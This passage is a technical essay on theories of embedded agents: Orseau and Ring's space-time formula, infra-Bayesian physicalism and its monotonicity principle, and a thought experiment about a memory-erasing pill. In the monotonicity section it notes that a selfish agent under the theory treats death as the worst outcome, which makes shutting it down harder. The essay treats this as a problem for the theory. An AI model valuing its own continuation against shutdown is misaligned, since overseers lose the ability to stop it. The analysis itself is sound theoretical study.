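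The environment computes the agent's next program from all of the agent's programs so far. The best agent is the initial program $\pi_1$ with the highest value among programs no longer than some limit $\tilde{l}$. Without this limit, the best program might be infinitely long. A time limit is unnecessary because the environment determines how fast the agent computes. The formula can therefore account for the heat that thinking produces, which determines the outcome of the Heating Up game.

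The only choice left in this formula is the programmers' choice of $\pi_1$. After that, the agent's decisions are events in the world like any others.

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, where the agent begins as a small square of cells. Its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern, its "heart", survives, and 0 afterwards. Small moving patterns called gliders may come from outside and destroy the heart. If a bare heart has a 10% chance of being destroyed at each step, it lasts 10 steps on average. A square that also builds a wall, reducing the risk to 2%, lasts 50. The formula scores the second square higher, even if nothing in it represents the goal of survival.

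A glider that destroys the heart and a glider that gives the agent useful information are both changes in $\pi_t$. The formula therefore includes every side channel but cannot distinguish side channels from percepts. It also doesn't track the agent. The heart may drift away from its original cells, and Orseau and Ring accept that the boundary may soon blur or disappear. They leave open where the agent ends and what it means for an agent to die.

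### Whether it assumes too little

Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a model which treats the agent as bits on the environment's tape assumes enough to be a useful theory of intelligence. Their doubt is reasonable, because we can make any initial program optimal by choosing a utility function that rewards a world for having started with that program. So the formula alone doesn't imply that a good agent learns, plans or remembers anything. AIXI's stronger assumptions let us prove theorems, such as the limit on its excess surprise in any computable environment.

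Orseau and Ring also note that once the environment can read the agent's code, every agent has some environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and gives every other agent a reward of 1. No reward-seeking agent can therefore match all its rivals in every environment, even in the long run.

Soares objects that to use the formula, someone has to supply a distribution $\rho$ that already contains our beliefs about the world, but how to form such beliefs is the question naturalized induction is supposed to answer. Orseau and Ring say they lack insight into $\rho$. Kosoy told Filan that their solution had problems and "did not really take off".

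This is useful as a standard for judging agents, because it counts every way an agent can fail, including failures that the agent can't represent. A score that left out overheating or damaged memory would rank some agents wrongly. But I think Wyeth and Hutter are right that it isn't a theory of intelligence. To get a theory from it, one would have to add assumptions about how worlds like ours affect the agents in them. Orseau and Ring mention one in passing, that our universe allows intelligent patterns to last, partly because skulls protect them. The theorem about hardened AIXI depends on a stronger one, that the environment can change the agent's actions but not its program or memory.

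### Worlds and the programs they run

Kosoy and Appel want an agent that can learn about a physical world without a separate bridge between that world and itself. Their agent knows its own program, which programmers can arrange with a standard trick, and it tries to work out where in the world that program is running and on what inputs. If a hypothesis implies that the program is running on the input "red room", it predicts that the agent will see a red room.

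The theory belongs to a larger project called infra-Bayesianism, which replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them. The agent judges each action by its worst expected result over the set. Suppose a machine pays 10 with a probability known only to be between 0.3 and 0.6. An infra-Bayesian agent values a turn at 3, and will earn at least that on average whatever the true probability is. Using a set suits an agent that is smaller than its world, because the set can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. Economists call uncertainty without a single given probability Knightian.

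A hypothesis in Kosoy and Appel's theory is a joint claim about the physical state of the world, $\varphi$, and a complete list, $\gamma$, of what every program outputs. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a later account that also revises the theory, gives two examples of entries on such a list: the product of 7 and 9, and a particular brain's response to a particular kiss. Most possible lists contain wrong answers, and the agent doesn't know which list is correct.

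The bridge transform works out from such a hypothesis which programs the world is running. It adds a third item, $\alpha$, the set of lists that the physical world leaves open. A program is running if every list in $\alpha$ gives it the same output. If the lists in $\alpha$ gave different values for 7 times 9, nothing in the world could depend on the product, so nobody could have calculated it or laid 63 objects in seven rows of nine.

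Let $\Xi$ be the hypothesis, that is, the set of probability assignments it allows for pairs $(\gamma, \varphi)$. An assignment $\omega$ for triples $(\gamma, \alpha, \varphi)$ belongs to the bridge transform of $\Xi$ if $\gamma$ is always in $\alpha$ and, for every function $s$ that replaces lists with lists,

$$\mathrm{pr}\;\chi\;(s \times \mathrm{id})_{*}\,\omega \;\in\; \Xi$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. We replace each list $\gamma$ with $s(\gamma)$, delete the cases where the new list is not in $\alpha$, and then ignore $\alpha$. The hypothesis must allow the result. It also allows any assignment with lower probabilities, so deleting cases can't violate this requirement. In other words, we may change the outputs of programs as we like, provided that the physical world doesn't depend on them.

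Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a hypothesis says that a screen shows the program's output but gives no probabilities for what the output is. To check whether the screen could show 0 while both outputs are left open, we start with the case where the screen shows 0 and the output is 0, then change only the output to 1. The hypothesis forbids the new case because the screen doesn't match the output, so the program must be running. If the screen is instead broken and always shows 0, the hypothesis allows the new case, so the program may not be running.

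This example also shows why Kosoy says that ordinary probability fails here. Suppose the screen is still broken, but the agent believes that each output has a probability of one half. If both outputs are open, we may replace 0 with 1 everywhere, which gives output 1 a probability of 1. The hypothesis allows only one half, so the test fails. The only full assignments that pass are those in which the world fixes the output, so the agent has to conclude that the program is running even though nothing depends on it. Kosoy claims more generally that with ordinary probabilities, more or less every program always counts as running. The test works only if the agent leaves the probability of the output completely unspecified.

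A program can also run with some probability. For a program with two outputs, Kosoy and Appel prove that the probability that it isn't running is at most the overlap between the physical results of the two outputs. In room A, for example, 30% of the time the radiation robot's arm does the opposite of what the program chose. If the program chooses the right movement, the arm makes that movement with probability 0.7 and the wrong one with probability 0.3. If it chooses the wrong movement, these probabilities are reversed. The overlap is $0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6$, so if the physical state records only the arm's movement, the program is running with a probability of at least 0.4. A state that also recorded the processor's activity could show more clearly that the program was running.

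Side channels therefore appear as changes in the link between physics and the program. Interference may weaken the link (as in room A), end it (as an anvil would), or cause the world to run the program on a false history.

Kosoy and Appel deliberately have the agent take responsibility only for what it does with real memories when it compares policies. A history counts as real if the world has run the program on every earlier stage of it. Without this rule, an agent could never rule out that someone had just started it with invented memories, so it could never safely learn from the past. Sleep doesn't break the rule, because the history continues the next morning from where it stopped. But if something writes a false memory into the agent, the theory treats whatever the agent does next as outside the agent's control.

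In an ordinary environment with a Cartesian boundary, the theory should agree with the standard one, and Kosoy and Appel show that it does. Their agent expects the same loss from each policy as a dualistic agent would. The expected losses can differ if the environment runs simulations of the agent, because the agent then counts the simulated experiences as its own. AIXI has no obvious physicalist version, because it is uncomputable and so has no finite program to look for.

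### The monotonicity principle

In the example of the broken screen, the agent can't rule out that the program is running. Suppose the output is 0 and the physical world fixes it. Replacing 0 with 1 gives a list outside $\alpha$, which we delete, so the program passes the test. The same thing happens with every program. Kosoy's explanation is that any description of the world may be coarse, and a finer one might reveal more programs running in details the agent hadn't noticed.

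This restricts what the agent can want. The agent plans for the worst case, and if it wants a program not to run, the worst case is always that the program is running anyway. Kosoy and Appel therefore require that an agent's loss never increase when more programs run, which they call the monotonicity principle.

One strange consequence is that the agent can't prefer that a program which simulates someone suffering should not run. Another is that, for a selfish agent, death has to be the worst outcome and extra copies of itself can never make things worse, because the best-off copy determines the loss. Kosoy and Appel note that this makes it harder to get a selfish agent to shut down. People don't seem to have such preferences, since we can imagine worlds we would consider worse than nothing.

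Kosoy and Appel suggest four responses, starting with the one they find most plausible. The first is that humans may not be perfect physicalists, in which case we need a theory of dualistic agents in a physical world. The second is that the mathematics may be wrong. The third is that an agent can never be certain that death is the end, so what looks like a preference for death may be a belief in some kind of afterlife. The fourth is to accept the principle. The third response seems weak to me, because it explains away a preference by attributing to people a belief that many deny. In a later review of the work, Kosoy called the principle the strongest objection to the theory and said that every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange. She still considered the theory her best guess about naturalized induction.

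*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* changes the mathematics by using a "conservative" bridge transform, which starts from the assignments that leave as many lists open as possible and so doesn't add running programs without a reason. With the broken screen, the agent can then be sure that the program isn't running, and can prefer that it not run. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar change and warned against it. They wanted an agent's uncertainty to shrink whenever it moves to a more detailed description of the world. A change of this kind loses that property, and they expected the loss to make learning harder. The revision removes the restriction on preferences, but answering their warning would require a theorem about learning.

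*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* applies the theory to physics and describes the framework as still "somewhat tentative". In their post, Kosoy and Appel don't prove anything about how well the agent learns, and they call their definition of responsibility provisional. Most of the theory's advantages over bridge hypotheses are therefore still only expected.

### A pill that erases a memory

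Suppose a robot learns the combination of a safe at one o'clock. At two, a stranger offers it a reward of 3 to take a "pill" that erases everything it has stored since noon. The robot receives this reward just before the pill takes effect. At three, it can open the safe for a reward of 10, but only if it has the combination. It could write the combination on paper before taking the pill. The table shows the value of each plan. The last two rows assume that the robot knows what the pill does.

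| Theory | Take the pill | Refuse | Write a note, then take the pill |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | 13 | 10 | 13 |
| Naturalized induction | $13 - 10p$ | 10 | 13 |
| Space-time embedded intelligence | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Infra-Bayesian physicalism (selfish agent) | 3 | 10 | 10 |

AIXI can't represent losing a memory. It expects to have the combination at three whatever happens, so it takes the pill, sees no reason to write a note, and ends up with 3.

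In naturalized induction, the physical world contains the pill and the memory cells, and a bridge can link the robot's memories to what those cells hold. Here $p$ is the probability that the robot gives to such bridges rather than ones on which its memories survive the erasure. The robot will write a note if it can. Without paper, it should refuse the pill if $p$ is more than 0.3. If the robot has never lost a memory, its memories may not help it tell these bridges apart, and $p$ then depends on prior probabilities that nobody knows how to set. Seeing other robots forget is evidence only if its prior favours bridges that treat all robots alike. Naturalized induction is only a theory of belief, so the values in the table also assume the usual rule of maximising expected reward.

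In Orseau and Ring's formula, the pill is another step in which the environment computes the agent's next program, with part of the memory blank. The prediction is exact if $\rho$ models the pill correctly. But the recommendation is for the programmers, who should install a program that writes the note. That program needn't understand forgetting, since one that writes down every number it sees would do just as well here.

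Infra-Bayesian physicalism gives an odder description. After the pill takes effect, the world runs the robot's program on a history that goes straight from noon to the moment of waking. The world had already run the program on every earlier stage of that history, so the history counts as real. The robot can therefore plan for it, for example by deciding in advance to trust a note in its own handwriting. But under the theory there are now two lives that branch at noon. In one, the robot learns the combination, earns 3 and stops. In the other, it wakes up, reads the note and earns 10, with no record of the 3. A selfish agent counts only its best-off copy, so it values this plan at 10 and is indifferent between taking the pill with a note and refusing it. An agent that cared about more than its own histories could count both rewards.

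A pill that erased only the hour from noon to one and left later memories intact would be a bigger problem for this theory. The remaining history would jump from noon to one o'clock. The world has never run the program on the early stages of that history, because at one o'clock the robot still remembered the missing hour. The history therefore doesn't count as real. Under Kosoy and Appel's definition of a selfish agent, the robot would have to treat taking the pill as its own death, even if it forgot only an hour of small talk and still remembered the combination. Kosoy and Appel describe that definition as somewhat arbitrary, and a better one might avoid this result. But the rule that lets the agent trust its memory also prevents it from planning for life after an ordinary memory gap.
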